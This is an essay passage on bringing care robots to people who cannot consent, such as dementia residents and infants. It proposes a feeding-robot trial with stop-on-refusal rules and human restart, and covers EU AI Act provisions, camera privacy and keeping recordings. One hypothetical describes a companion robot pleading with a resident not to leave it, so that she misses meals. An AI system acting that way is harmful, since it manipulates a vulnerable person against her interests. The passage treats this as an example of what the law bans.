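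A robot seal should never stay on the lap of someone who pushes it off, since removing it does no serious harm. If a resident resists washing or urgent treatment, the machine should still stop, and a human caregiver should decide whether to continue by hand. The caregiver can try a warmer room or a different aide, or notice that the resident is fighting because her shoulder hurts. The law also requires a reasonable belief at the time, which a program cannot hold.

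Stopping has to be safe as well. Freezing a hoist halfway would leave a frightened woman hanging in the air, so the hoist should lower her gently to the bed or chair.

### A protocol for one resident

No standard procedure exists for introducing a care robot to someone who cannot consent. For the resident who turns her head from the spoon, a nursing home could combine the study procedures and legal rules like this:

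1. Her daughter approves one use of the feeding robot, at lunch, for four weeks, with an aide at the table. Before agreeing, she sees it working and learns what it records and who would feed her mother without it. If she has no legal authority, the home makes a best-interests decision after consulting her, and writes down its reasons.
2. Before the robot arrives, the daughter and two aides list the ways in which the resident refuses food from a person, such as pressing her lips together or gripping the tray. They also list movements that only look like refusal. If she has no sign that they can recognise reliably, the robot does not feed her.
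3. For the first four days, an aide feeds her with the robot beside them, still at first and later moving an empty spoon. If she tolerates it, the home chooses 12 of the next 24 lunches at random for the robot, and an aide feeds her at the rest. Suppose she breaks off nine of the robot's lunches and three of the aide's. If the robot made no difference, at least nine of those 12 refusals would fall on its days only about 2% of the time. Staff need not wait for such evidence, because one frightening meal is reason enough to end the trial.
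4. At any sign on the list, the robot withdraws the spoon and keeps still. It does the same if its camera loses her face or the software cannot classify what she is doing, and it never coaxes her. Only the aide can restart it, and after a second stop the aide takes over the meal.
5. After four weeks the permission lapses unless someone from outside the home renews it. The reviewer meets the resident, watches a meal, and compares her weight, her refusals and her hours of human company with the figures from before. A new sedative, a loss of weight or a change in how she refuses brings the review forward.

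The Danish robot also had an emergency button, and researchers controlled it remotely while staff stood by. These are sensible precautions, but the resident may be unable to reach a button or understand what it does, so her ordinary ways of refusing must also stop the robot.

This procedure saves the home no labour, because an aide has to sit through every lunch, so the home has little reason to use the robot for someone who cannot control it. That may be the right result until trials include people like her.

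### What European law adds

The European Union's AI Act (2024) could give a ward some of the protection she cannot provide for herself. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if the developer did not intend this effect. A companion robot might well break the rule if it pleaded with a resident not to leave it and she kept missing meals as a result. A robot cat that she mistook for a real one probably would not, unless the mistake seriously harmed her.

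The Act treats software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data as emotion recognition. This includes a program that judges from facial expressions whether a resident is happy or angry. The Act's recitals, which explain its rules, exclude physical states such as pain and tiredness, so a program that detects only pain is not covered. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A care home is a workplace, so a camera that reads residents' faces should not also assess the aides' moods.

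Elsewhere the Act generally classes emotion recognition as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to inform the people exposed to it. Telling a woman with advanced dementia achieves little, so the home should tell her guardian too. The duties for high-risk systems would help her more, as they include keeping logs, considering the risks to vulnerable groups, and designing the system so that a person can intervene or stop it.

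Those duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as emotion recognition, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The ban on exploiting vulnerability has applied since February 2025. Until the duties apply, a home can write similar requirements into its vendor contract.

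### Cameras and the other people in the room

A robot that watches for refusal has to collect data about the person, and often about everyone near her. A guardian who consents to a camera for her mother cannot consent for the woman in the next bed, a visiting grandson or the aides. The UK Supreme Court accepted that carers can overuse or misuse electronic monitoring even in someone's own home.

Up to seven residents were present at once in the Danish study. If each of seven people had an independent 10% chance of refusing to be filmed, all seven would agree only about 48% of the time. A home that respected every refusal would have to switch the camera off more than half the time, or point it narrowly enough to capture only one person. It should use no camera in bathrooms, where a washing robot could instead sense through its arm when someone pushes back.

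Ohno and colleagues let people agree to the robot without agreeing to a camera. Some preferred that the researchers take notes instead of filming, and those who were filmed could watch the footage and confirm that the team could use it. The PARO robot processes sound internally and discards it. Graf and colleagues published drawings instead of video stills because they were not allowed to use identifiable images.

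Deleting all recordings immediately would protect privacy but destroy any evidence that a robot had ignored a refusal. A reasonable compromise is to keep a short clip from each stop, and a few from random moments when the robot did not stop, until the review. The random clips could show refusals that the software missed, since the robot would not have stopped for those. The reviewer could watch the clips with the daughter, and the home could then delete them.

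*Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in dementia research* (Ko and Cho, 2026) examined 18 reviews and found that some concerns about data governance did not fit the usual four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. One reason may be that these principles mostly concern how to treat one patient, while a recording of a shared room is not part of any one person's care.

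Recordings of an infant may still exist when she becomes able to consent. Her parents can agree to a cot that logs her crying, but she may not want a company to have those logs when she is 20. The company should delete them once they are no longer needed for her care, unless her parents agree separately to their use in research. She should be able to withdraw that agreement when she is old enough to decide for herself.
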